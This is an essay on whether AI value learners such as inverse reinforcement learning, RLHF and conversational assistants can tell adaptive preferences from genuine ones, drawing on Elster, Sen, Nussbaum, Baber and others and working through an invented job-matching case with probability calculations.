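# Could a value learner apply a process-based or a content-based test for adaptive preferences?

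## Adaptive preferences and systems that learn what people want

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to the options they have. Most are harmless, as when somebody who moves inland loses interest in sailing and takes up hiking. Philosophers and economists worry about the ones that form under deprivation, when people come to want very little because they can get very little. These preferences have long been a problem for anyone who measures how well people live by how far they get what they want. They are now also a problem for people who build value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, comparisons or statements and then act on the result. A value learner may mistake a want that deprivation produced for a settled preference and keep serving it.

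The usual illustration of an adaptive preference is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster (2016) used the fable to argue against utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. Elster pointed out that they would find no loss of welfare in shutting the fox out of the vineyard, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so because he is convinced he cannot have them, and a preference that the exclusion produced can hardly justify it. An earlier version of the chapter containing this argument, *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (republished in 2010), also set out to give criteria for telling adaptive preferences from others. The fox in the fable also makes a mistake of fact, because the grapes are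 ripe. A fox who simply stopped wanting grapes would be a harder case, because he would have made no mistake.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen applied the problem to poverty. In *On Ethics and Economics*, he wrote that a person who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in comfort. In *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures given at Cambridge, Sen (1985) examined how economists had tried to infer well-being from a person's mind or conduct. He argued that happiness fails as the sole measure because social conditioning can leave an exploited, overworked and ill person satisfied with his lot. Desire fails because people who have been beaten down lose the courage to desire. When they do not want what they cannot afford, this may show "only an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment". Choice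 is only slightly better, partly because it reflects desire and partly because people choose for reasons other than their own good, such as the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great aunt. Sen still treated desires and choices as evidence of what people value, but as systematically biased evidence.

Sen also gave examples of the damage that the biases can do. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books, he discussed the claim that rural Indian women did not envy men or long for reform, which some people cited to dispute the need for change. He agreed that the claim was largely true at the time but rejected the inference, since nothing in history suggests that women will fail to value more freedom once they experience it. This forecast is about women in general and leaves open what any particular woman would want. His other example was illiteracy. The 1981 census found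 that 41 percent of Indian adults, and 28 percent of women, were literate, yet people often argued in policy debates that illiterate people were not acutely unhappy about it. Sen replied that illiteracy is a lack of freedom whether or not people mind it, because someone who cannot read also loses every other freedom that depends on reading and writing.

Researchers disagree about how common such adaptation is. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of that year. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay. Adaptation would produce that pattern, but so would a family's need for another wage.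 Robeyns also quotes David Clark, who reviewed the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

Philosophers have proposed two kinds of test for identifying which preferences should worry us. A process-based test assesses a preference by how it formed. Elster's account is process-based because it concerns the mental process by which an unreachable option changes what a person wants, and it doesn't rely on any view about what is good for that person. A content-based test assesses a preference by what the person wants. The preference is suspect if its object falls short on some list of goods, such as Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities.

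### How a system learns what people want

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward and a system learns by trial and error to maximise it. Specifying the reward is hard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls how a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. If designers cannot say exactly what people want, one remedy is to have the system learn it from people.

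Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from their behaviour. The learner starts with a record of the situations a person was in and what they did in each. It then searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a list of what the person does in every situation. A reward function also carries over to new situations, so engineers use the method to guide self-driving vehicles on roads that were not in the original demonstrations. The same paper calls the problem ill-posed because many different reward functions can yield the same behaviour.

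In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two answers from a language model and picks the better one. Developers use many of these picks to fit a reward function that scores chosen answers higher than rejected ones, then train the model to produce answers that score well. The people comparing answers are often not the people the finished system serves. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that applied methods typically pool many individuals' preferences, so the resulting reward function doesn't represent any one person.

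An assistant that infers wants from conversation is the loosest of the three. A user mentions that she is looking for sewing work, turns down a suggestion, complains about the bus, and the system adjusts what it offers next. It may never calculate an explicit reward function, but it is still a value learner because it estimates what she wants and acts on that estimate. Its advantage over the other two is that it can ask her.

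### The standard model of choice

To get from choices to values, a learner needs an assumption about how values produce choices. People are not perfectly consistent, so the assumption has to leave room for slips. The most common one in machine learning goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give it in this form:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

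Here c is one of the options open to the person, P(c) is the probability that the person chooses it, and U(c) is its utility, meaning how much the person values its outcome. E stands for expectation, the average utility weighted by how likely each outcome is. The exponential function, exp, gives each option a weight, and equal increases in expected utility multiply that weight by equal factors. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and an option's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options in the choice set.

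The remaining parameter, β, is the rationality parameter, which sets how closely choice follows value. When β is zero, the person picks at random. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the person always picks the option with the highest expected utility. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, the person picks it about 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 percent of the time when β is 3.

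A learner uses this formula in reverse, looking for the utilities that would have made the observed choices likely. If someone picks the same option week after week, the best-fitting utilities put that option far above the alternatives. Researchers also apply the formula to much more than actions. In a comparison, c is the answer that the rater picks. For speech, c is what a person says, which the model treats as a choice among the things the person could have said. The same equation therefore underlies all three kinds of learner, at least where their designers write one down.

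Critics have mostly objected to how the model treats mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, by overweighting losses or misjudging small probabilities, and that random noise around the optimum does not capture this. They are right, but a better theory of mistakes would not obviously help with adaptation. Someone whose wants have shrunk to fit her circumstances may choose perfectly in line with the wants she now has. The problem is in U, and the formula does not represent where U came from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues get closer to this problem when they object that reward-based alignment assumes preferences are static and asocial.

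### Three objections to following revealed preferences

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gives the best-known statement of why this matters for AI. He considers several things a system could be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and objective interests. Revealed preferences are those a person shows through behaviour. He grants that using them has advantages. The system can access the data, economists have studied the method for decades, and a system that tracks what people choose can respond sensibly in real time. He then raises three objections.

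People may prefer things that harm them because they do not know the consequences, are addicted, discount the future very steeply, or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others live, including others' sexuality and private conduct, and some of these preferences are malicious. A system that automatically counted preferences about others could restrict those people's freedom. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark about the person reconciled to deprivation and concludes that such people may want less because they mistakenly believe this is all they are entitled to hope for. A system that responds to their preferences would then act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

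The objection from adaptation is harder to meet than the other two. One can often tell that a preference is self-destructive or malicious by looking at what it is for, whereas an adapted preference may look modest and sensible. Gabriel next considers asking what the person would want if fully informed and logically consistent, which doesn't help much either. Information may correct the fox's mistake about the grapes, or a person's mistake about what she is entitled to. But someone who knows all about the alternative and no longer cares for it has no mistake to correct. When Gabriel turns to objective interests, he says they answer the problems of self-harm and harm to others, but he does not claim there that they settle adaptation. They might, since a standard of objective interest is closely related to a content-based test, though that would need an argument.

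*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) distinguishes whose preferences a system represents from whether those preferences are worth perpetuating. A system could encode every group's typical view of gender roles perfectly and still pass on the bias in those views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with AI systems. If so, a value learner is part of the circumstances people adapt to. For example, a service that never shows someone a certain kind of job, because she has never taken one, narrows her options.

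### An invented case: Rosa

Suppose Rosa uses a job-matching service. Every week for fifty weeks, it lists two kinds of work in her town, sewing at home and a job outside the home, and she takes the sewing. The standard choice model, applied to this record, assigns a much higher value to sewing at home than to the outside job. At least three different histories are consistent with the record.

In the barred history, the outside job was listed, but Rosa could never have taken it. Perhaps the employer does not hire women, or her family would not let her go. The record is consistent with her accepting the job as soon as she is allowed to.

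In the given-up history, Rosa once wanted the outside job but found it closed to her. Over time she stopped wanting it, like the fox with the grapes. If the service asked her now, she would sincerely say that she prefers to sew at home.

In the tried-both history, both kinds of work were open to Rosa. She spent time in the outside job and at home, compared the two, and settled on home. Her options affected her preference only in that she found out what they were like.

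The service has the same fifty entries whichever history is true, and its obvious next step is to send Rosa more sewing. If she tried both, sewing is what she wants, and pushing her towards the outside job would be an overriding error, which means treating a genuine preference as adaptive and acting against it. If she gave the job up because it was closed, sending more sewing is an entrenching error, which means treating an adaptive preference as genuine and so helping to keep the deprivation in place. If she was barred all along, more sewing also leaves her where she is, but the service's mistake is about her options, and she may have no adaptive preference.

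## What a record of choices can and cannot show

Rosa's job-matching service can misinterpret her fifty weeks of sewing in two ways. If she sews only because nobody would have given her the outside job, the service may mistake a forced choice for a preference. Or it may correctly infer that she now prefers sewing but wrongly infer that she always has, when she wanted the outside job until she found it was closed to her. A learner can often correct the first mistake by finding out which jobs were open to her. The second is harder to correct, because no further facts about her present options and choices will reveal it.

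### Making the best of a bad set of options

Many of the best-known examples of adaptive preference may be forced choices. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum argued that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and her work describes poor Indian women who put up with terrible conditions. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that most of these women never came to prefer their conditions.

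Baber's argument depends on what a preference is. Unlike a desire, a preference compares two things. Baber treats it as a disposition to choose, so a person prefers x to y if she would pick x over y after thinking it over with all the relevant information. Someone can therefore prefer clean water to dirty water without craving clean water, complaining about its absence or ever having thought it possible.

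One of Nussbaum's subjects, Jayamma, hauls bricks at a kiln for very low wages and does not protest. Nussbaum suggests that Jayamma lacks a sense that anyone is wronging her. Baber thinks she is being sensible. Jayamma would most like a better job, but women in her position don't get better jobs. She can do the bad job and be frustrated or do it without frustration, and she chooses to do it without frustration.

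Another subject, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She believed that her only alternative was homelessness, which she considered worse. When she learned that her own family would take her back, contrary to custom, she chose to live with them instead. A learner that watched her marriage and assumed that a safe home was available throughout would have concluded that she wanted to stay. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader calls this kind of mistake "psychologizing the structural". A reviewer of her book explains in economists' terms that revealed preferences show how a person ranks the options she has, but not how she would rank those she lacks.

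Baber reinterprets Nussbaum's interviews and adds none of her own. Her main evidence is what people do when a better option becomes available. In Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without clean water did not protest until a government programme arrived, then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum says the programme challenged entrenched preferences, while Baber says the women learned from it what they could get. Their behaviour fits both accounts, though Baber is surely right that they would not have said beforehand that they disliked clean water. Her reading is less obviously right for something like a job outside the home, which a well-informed person might or might not want.

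Baber extends the argument to what people say. In Nigeria, the share of women who told surveyors that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. Baber suggests that many respondents had been reporting the local rules, and that education later taught them to distinguish those rules from their own opinions. A simpler explanation, that they changed their minds, could also be true. This ambiguity is a practical problem for an assistant that learns from conversation, because a user who says "women here don't do that work" may be stating a fact, a preference or both.

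Baber accepts that preferences do sometimes change. Her example is the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, where hostages grew attached to their captors and turned down help from the authorities. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages did not take the better option when it appeared. Rosa resembles them if she gave up on the outside job and would now turn it down. Baber thinks such cases are rare among deprived women, but her argument doesn't help a learner that meets one. Offering a better option is also an imperfect test. Baber notes that people who have always been disappointed may hold back because they doubt that the offer is real.

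### Three weeks of home work

A numerical example using the exponential model shows both mistakes. The rationality parameter β is 1, and the service considers two hypotheses, that home work is worth 2 units more to Rosa than the outside job and that it is worth 2 units less. Before seeing any choices, the service gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 percent.

Suppose the service assumes that both jobs are open. If Rosa prefers home work, the probability that she picks it in a given week is

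e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

She picks home work 88 percent of the time if she prefers it, and 12 percent of the time, by mistake, if she prefers the outside job. Each week of home work therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers it by about 7.4 (e²). After three weeks the odds are about 403 to 1 (e⁶), and the service assigns a 99.8 percent probability to her preferring home work.

Now suppose that only home work was open to Rosa and the service's formula takes this into account. With a single option, the formula gives that option a probability of 1 whatever her values are. Each week multiplies the odds by 1, so the service's confidence stays at 50 percent. The record is identical in the two cases, so all of the extra confidence came from the assumption that Rosa had turned something down.

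A real service would often not know whether the outside job was open. Suppose it starts with a 50 percent chance that the job was closed all along, whatever Rosa's tastes. Its confidence that she prefers home never rises above 64 percent. By the fiftieth week that confidence has fallen back to about 50 percent, and the service is 99.9 percent sure that the job was closed, because a Rosa who preferred home by 2 units and had a free choice would have chosen the outside job about six times by then, and she never did. This result depends on ruling out stronger tastes. If home work might be worth 10 units more to her, a free choice would also be expected to produce an unbroken record, and the service can no longer tell a strong taste from a closed job. But a learner that keeps its uncertainty about the options at least avoids the false 99.8 percent confidence.

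Knowing Rosa's options does not help the service tell whether she has adapted. Suppose the employer now hires women and the service knows Rosa could have the job tomorrow. One woman in her position tried both kinds of work and has preferred home by 2 units ever since. Another preferred the outside job by 2 units, gave it up as hopeless, and now prefers home by 2 units. Each picks home work with probability 0.88, so a week of home work multiplies the odds between the two histories by 0.88/0.88, which is 1, and no number of present choices can separate them. Asking each woman what she wants now would not separate them either, because in this model her answer depends on the same present values. A record from when the second woman still wanted the job might separate them.

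The service is right about what the second woman wants today. It goes wrong only if it treats her preference as one she has always had, or as one she formed when both jobs were open to her.

### When the learner assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) is the main study of what happens when a learner is wrong about a person's options. It opens with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

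They sort such errors into five classes, based on how the set of options the robot assumes compares with the set the person really had, and whether the person could have picked the best option across both sets. They leave out cases where the person picks an option outside the set the robot assumed, since the robot can then detect its mistake and fall back on safe behaviour.

Freedman and colleagues compared the classes by running simulations on four square grids, each 20 squares on a side. A path starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner. Squares contain varying amounts of lava, and the true reward function combines a reward for reaching the goal with penalties for lava and for each step. The robot is given the reward for the goal and has to infer the two penalties. For each class and grid, the researchers drew six pairs of choice sets at random. A simulated person demonstrated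 the best path in her set. The robot then inferred the reward function twice, once assuming her true set and once assuming the wrong one, and planned a path from each estimate. Regret is how much worse the path based on the wrong set scored under the true reward function than the path based on the true set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to bring the robot's estimate closer to the true reward function.

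| Class | The robot's assumed set | Could the person pick the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the person's real set | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | The real set plus extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps the real set | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | The real set plus extra options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps the real set | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in B3 comes from a few cases with very large regret, the largest being 24.7. A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would pick the same path from either set, and each pairing of sets is as likely as its reverse, the expected regret is zero.

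In B3, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot thinks she had. In one example, she has only two paths, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse path and assumes she could have taken various shorter paths with less lava. It therefore concludes that she wants long walks and lava, which is the opposite of the truth, even though she made the right choice.

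Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake on a fifth grid. People tend to hear "goal" as the place where a path must end, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended there. The robot also considered a path that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. When the person demonstrated a long path that ran through lava, the robot inferred that she had rejected the safe one, which she had never considered. This error about a single path produced a regret of 0.666.

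If Rosa wants the outside job and cannot have it, her case belongs to B2, because the service's set contains her one real option, home work, and one she would have liked better. B2 looks fairly mild in the simulations, but Freedman and colleagues explain that it avoids the worst case only when the person really had more than one option, because she then prefers her choice to at least one other option in the robot's set. Rosa's only option is the worst in the service's set, so the service becomes 99.8 percent sure of the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise erring on the side of assuming a large choice set, which would make things worse for her. Their other suggestion, that a robot check its choice set with the person, would serve her better.

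This is a preliminary workshop paper that used simulated people on toy grids, and most of its choice sets were random. The assumption it examined is still common. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that one of its models is limited by assuming complete information about the available choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves something out, the learned reward may reflect people's constraints and beliefs. Rosa's learned reward function would then show a dislike of factories because the factory gate was closed to her.

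Comparing many people can reveal hidden constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts people into groups with similar preferences, looks for constraints that bind every group, and then estimates each group's preferences separately. If women in Rosa's town differ in everything else and none ever takes the outside job, probably none of them can. The method assumes that a constraint is absolute and the same for everyone, so it would miss a ban by one woman's family. It could also mistake a shared lack of interest for a constraint, if the employer lifted its ban after every woman in town had stopped wanting the job.

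### What more data would settle

A reward function is identifiable if enough data would single it out. Behaviour alone cannot do this, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the ambiguity that remains. Suppose Rosa received a bonus whenever she entered some situation and lost it when she left. Her rewards would change at every step, but her options would still compare the same way, so she would behave exactly as before and no observer could detect the bonus from her behaviour.

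Researchers usually deal with this by fixing one value in advance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once the learner knows the reward of a reference action. The service could set the reward of sewing to zero and measure everything else against it. It could then rank Rosa's options, but the ranking wouldn't show whether sewing is good for her or merely the least bad option. Vasanti's ranking of her marriage above the street likewise didn't show whether the marriage was good for her.

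The size of a preference is harder to recover than its direction, because in the exponential model it can be inferred only from how often a person departs from her usual choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore excludes people who never depart from it. The same paper shows that a wrong guess about how random a person's choices are only rescales her reward function. If Rosa's β were 2 and her preference for home only 1 unit, she would still pick home 88 percent of the time. The rescaling does no harm while the service is ranking her own options, but it could matter when a developer pools her values with other people's.

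Choices that look like mistakes may also be good decisions. Economists use the same formula, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that in their models the person always picks her best option, and her choices look random because she can see things the observer cannot. For example, Rosa might skip a week of sewing because a child is ill.

People may also fail to look properly at what they turn down. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a comparison between two options as

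log odds = η + β · Δ

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one choice's probability to the other's. Δ is the difference in value that the person would see if she thought it through. β measures how much attention she pays to that difference, and it can vary from one comparison to the next. η is a default, such as a habit or a pull towards whatever comes first on the page. If Rosa prefers home by 2 units and has no default, her log odds are 2. If she prefers the outside job by 2 units but has a default of 4 towards home, her log odds are also 2. Xing proves that in general no analysis of such comparisons, however many there are, can separate values, attention and defaults.

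Some signs of this show up in real data. If people's choices reflected a single score for each option, the log odds would add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, from A to B to C and back to A. In votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, Xing found departures from this rule too large for sampling noise to explain. In a separate experiment on visual judgements, people's response times carried information, missing from their choices, about the size of a difference. A job service could record how long Rosa looks at a listing, though a long look might mean interest, confusion or regret.

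Some kinds of decision also reveal more than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies decisions made without knowing the right answer, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A doctor who minimises expected harm treats when the probability of a heart attack passes some threshold, and that threshold shows how she weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack. An observer can locate the threshold from many borderline cases, but not from clear-cut cases alone, because she would decide those the same way under almost any threshold.

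By the same reasoning, the service could learn more from Rosa by seeing how her choices change as her chances of getting a job improve. If she never applies for a job that she has a 1 percent chance of getting, the service learns very little about how much she wants it. If her chances rise to 20 percent and then 60 percent, the point at which she starts applying shows how much she wants the job compared with the trouble of applying. But the service would have to know what she believes her chances are, and those beliefs could be wrong, as Vasanti's were about her family. The method would also measure only what Rosa wants now.

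Rosa may still be finding out what she likes, as she was when she tried both jobs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose choices improve with experience until, on average, they no longer fall short of the best. In general, a value learner can infer from such a person's behaviour only which action she prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the rest. The paper gets stronger results by assuming that she approaches the exponential model as she learns. The accuracy of those results depends on how often she visits each situation, so Rosa would need to have spent real time in the outside job.

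*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that although training on human feedback can produce useful behaviour, the comparisons in the data only partly determine the reward function and give no information about options that nobody compared. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that a stricter model of the person leaves fewer candidate reward functions but adds an error of unknown size if the model is false. It recommends collecting more feedback where possible. A learner may get no warning that its model is false. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the standard method can find a reward function to fit any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, even if that function does not match the person's actual values.

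### Separating values from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how people pursue what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she values, and a planner p, which is whatever turns her values into actions, including her biases and false beliefs. Together these produce her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation:

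p(R) = π

A learner that knows her whole policy can already predict everything she will do. The question is whether it can also infer p and R from that policy.

A record of choices cannot by itself show what a person values, because for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Rosa may value home work and be good at getting what she values. She may value nothing and sew out of habit. Or she may hate home work and reliably do what she hates. All three descriptions predict all her choices. Without further assumptions, whatever the learner does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the learner's actions at least half as bad as the worst possible. Watching her in more situations cannot rule out any of these descriptions, because the argument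 already assumes that the learner knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner cannot rule out the silly descriptions by preferring the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the person's policy, and the silly descriptions contain hardly anything else, so they are among the shortest. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so a description of Rosa as skilfully pursuing what she hates is almost as simple as one of her skilfully pursuing what she wants. A sensible description is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how strongly each bias affects her, though they argue for this informally and do not prove it. Their other claims require a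 programming language that can express basic operations briefly, which is a mild condition.

An appendix to the paper discusses a case close to adaptation, in which a manipulative advertisement changes what someone buys. She may still be rational and now value the product, or her values may be unchanged and the advertisement may have pushed her into acting against them. Both descriptions fit everything she does. In Rosa's case, the closed job takes the place of the advertisement. Either her values changed when she gave up, or she still values the outside job and years of exclusion have distorted how she pursues it. Baber and Elster disagree about the fox in the same way. Elster thinks the fox stopped wanting the grapes, while Baber thinks he preferred them all along and deceived himself.

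To choose between such descriptions, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These concern what people value or what counts as acting reasonably, and observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree that a friend is acting against her own interests. The exponential model makes one such assumption, that people pick what they value more often than what they don't, which rules out the Rosa who pursues what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, object that the model treats all mistakes as noise. Laidlaw and Russell instead assume that a person makes the best decision she can while ignoring some of the evidence, and under certain conditions they can then recover her values exactly.

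A value learner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to charm her opponent by losing to him and believe, from his confident manner, that he will win. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell which, but only by assuming that the parts labelled as estimates of the cards or of her opponent's behaviour are labelled correctly.

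None of these assumptions was designed to handle adaptive preferences. A learner that accepts the exponential model and knows Rosa's options can only estimate her present values. It needs a further reason to treat those values differently if she came to them by giving up. A process-based or content-based test could supply that reason, but the test would have to come from outside the record of choices. The process-based test would also need facts about Rosa's past that the record does not contain.

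## What process-based tests need to know

The facts a process-based test needs about Rosa's past depend on the test. Her earlier wants and options are a start, but they don't settle much. In the history where Rosa gave up on the outside job, suppose she never decided to stop wanting it. If asked about it, she says that factory work is dirty and badly paid. Her neighbour Marta wanted the same job and was also refused. Marta noticed that longing for it was making her miserable, so she set out to enjoy sewing and succeeded. The two women have had the same wants, options and fifty weeks of sewing, but for Elster only Rosa's preference is a problem.

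### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster used the phrase "adaptive preference formation" for what happened to Rosa. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and the want fades because losing the want brings relief. The person doesn't intend this and usually doesn't notice it. Elster called what Marta did "character planning" and thought it compatible with autonomy, which means roughly that a person's wants are her own. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), an article on what makes some of these preferences a problem, notes that people fit their wants to their options in both cases. So for Elster, fitting wants to options is harmless unless it happens in the wrong way.

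His test depends on four facts about Rosa. She must have wanted the job before. The job must have been closed to her, or she must have thought it was. The closure, real or supposed, must have caused her to stop wanting it. And she must not have brought the change about on purpose.

The cause of a preference matters because people also change their minds by learning. Elster expected a preference based on experience of both options to persist when the available options changed, and an adapted preference to tend to reverse when the closed option opened. If Rosa had tried both kinds of work and settled on sewing, she would still prefer it when a factory job opened. But an adapted preference can also outlast the restriction that produced it, so if Rosa turns the job down, she may have learned or she may have adapted.

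Elster also suggested that adaptive preference formation, as in Rosa's case, tends to lower a person's opinion of what she cannot have, while character planning, as in Marta's, tends to raise her opinion of what she can. Suppose both women used to value the outside job at 3 and sewing at 1. Rosa now values the job at −1, and Marta now values sewing at 5. Each prefers sewing to the job by 2 units, so a value learner cannot distinguish the women by their choices between those two.

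Choices involving a third kind of work could distinguish Marta from Rosa. If both have always valued office cleaning at 1, and β is 1, Marta now picks sewing over cleaning about 98 percent of the time, while Rosa still picks it half the time. The service would need choices from before the change to know that sewing and cleaning used to have equal value, and it would have to assume that the value of cleaning had not changed. Even then it would have found only a tendency, since Marta could have planned her change by dwelling on what she disliked about factories.

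Elster also proposed a condition that doesn't depend on a person's history. If she wants to do something, and is free to do it and free not to do it, then necessity has not shaped her want, though she might still want it for some other poor reason, such as conformity. A learner would need to know only what she wants now and what she is free to do now. But if the factory starts hiring women this month, Rosa is free to take either job, and her preference passes even though years of exclusion produced it. Elster's complaint was about how wants arise, so the relevant freedom is the freedom Rosa had when she stopped wanting the job, even if necessity no longer sustains her preference once she can act against it.

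### Explanations, reasons and second thoughts

The philosopher Ben Colburn agreed with Elster that unconscious adaptation undermines autonomy, but thought Elster had not properly explained why. His explanation, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), is that adapted preferences involve covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a preference and the person is necessarily unaware of that explanation. Someone under covert influence has not decided on the preference for herself. Marta is not under covert influence, because she knows exactly why she likes sewing.

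The word "necessarily" matters here. Most people cannot say why they like the music they like, and they would still like it if they found out that they got the taste from an older sister. But the fox cannot keep telling himself that the grapes are sour while admitting that he believes it only because he can't reach them. So a learner has to know both that Rosa is unaware of why she went off the factory and whether her preference could survive her finding out.

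A service could tell her what explains her preference. If she then stopped disliking the factory, Colburn's diagnosis would look right. If she still disliked it, the service would learn little, because she might not believe the explanation. The preference might also have gained other supports over the years, such as a good sewing machine and regular customers, so that its original cause no longer explains why she has it now.

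*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* looks instead at the person's reasons. It argues that some adapted preferences involve a mistake in reasoning, where the person changes the content of the reasons behind her preference because an option is unavailable. She can make the same mistake with the weight she gives a reason. A driver with a long commute may care more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior. If he cannot get the economical car, he can sensibly buy the elegant one. But he has no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less than he thought, because his commute is no shorter.

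Rosa seems to have made this mistake. She used to think the factory paid well and now calls it badly paid, though its wages haven't changed. She would have made no mistake if she had said that the factory paid better but wouldn't hire her, so she had put her effort into sewing. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* allows that an option's unavailability can count in an overall decision without changing what the option is like. To apply this test, a learner needs to know Rosa's reasons before and after the change, and whether anything else happened that would justify the new ones, such as a pay cut.

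Donald Bruckner's test requires much less. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), he argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he used the person's own appraisal to distinguish these from the rest. Roughly, Rosa's preference for sewing is rational and worth pursuing if she endorses it on reflection. A service could ask her whether she does without knowing anything about her past. But the standards she uses to reflect may have adapted too. If Rosa has come to believe that factories are no place for a woman, she will sincerely endorse her preference. She might answer differently if she reflected on how the preference formed, but then somebody would have to tell her that history.

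A theory of welfare can use any of these tests as an exclusion criterion. All preferences, including adaptive ones, then count unless they formed in a way the criterion rules out. A learner without information about how a preference formed therefore counts it by default. For example, a service that has no data on Rosa's past has no reason to exclude her preference, so it keeps sending her sewing.

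| Test | Earlier wants | Earlier options | Cause | Awareness | Present freedom | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: adaptive preference formation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether she planned the change | No | No |
| Elster: freedom to do otherwise | No | Yes, if the option has only just opened | No | No | Yes | No |
| Colburn: covert influence | Only if the preference replaced another | Yes | Yes | Whether the preference could survive it | No | No |
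| *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*: altered reasons | Yes, with the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bruckner: the person's own appraisal | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only Bruckner's test and the simple version of the freedom condition can be applied using only facts about the present, and Rosa can pass both. The other tests depend on what caused a preference, which is much harder to find out than a date, a want or a job listing.

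### Wants that never changed

Jayamma, the brick carrier in Nussbaum's study, raises a problem for any test that looks for a change. Nussbaum presents her as someone who had never expected better treatment, although the kiln paid women less than men. Rosa lost a want. If Nussbaum is right about Jayamma, she never had one to lose, because she grew up with the arrangement and got used to it. Elster's test would find no earlier want and so no adaptation. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* would likewise have no earlier reasons to compare with her present ones. Yet lifelong habituation of this kind is exactly what worried Sen and Nussbaum. (On Baber's reading of Jayamma, there is no adapted preference to detect.)

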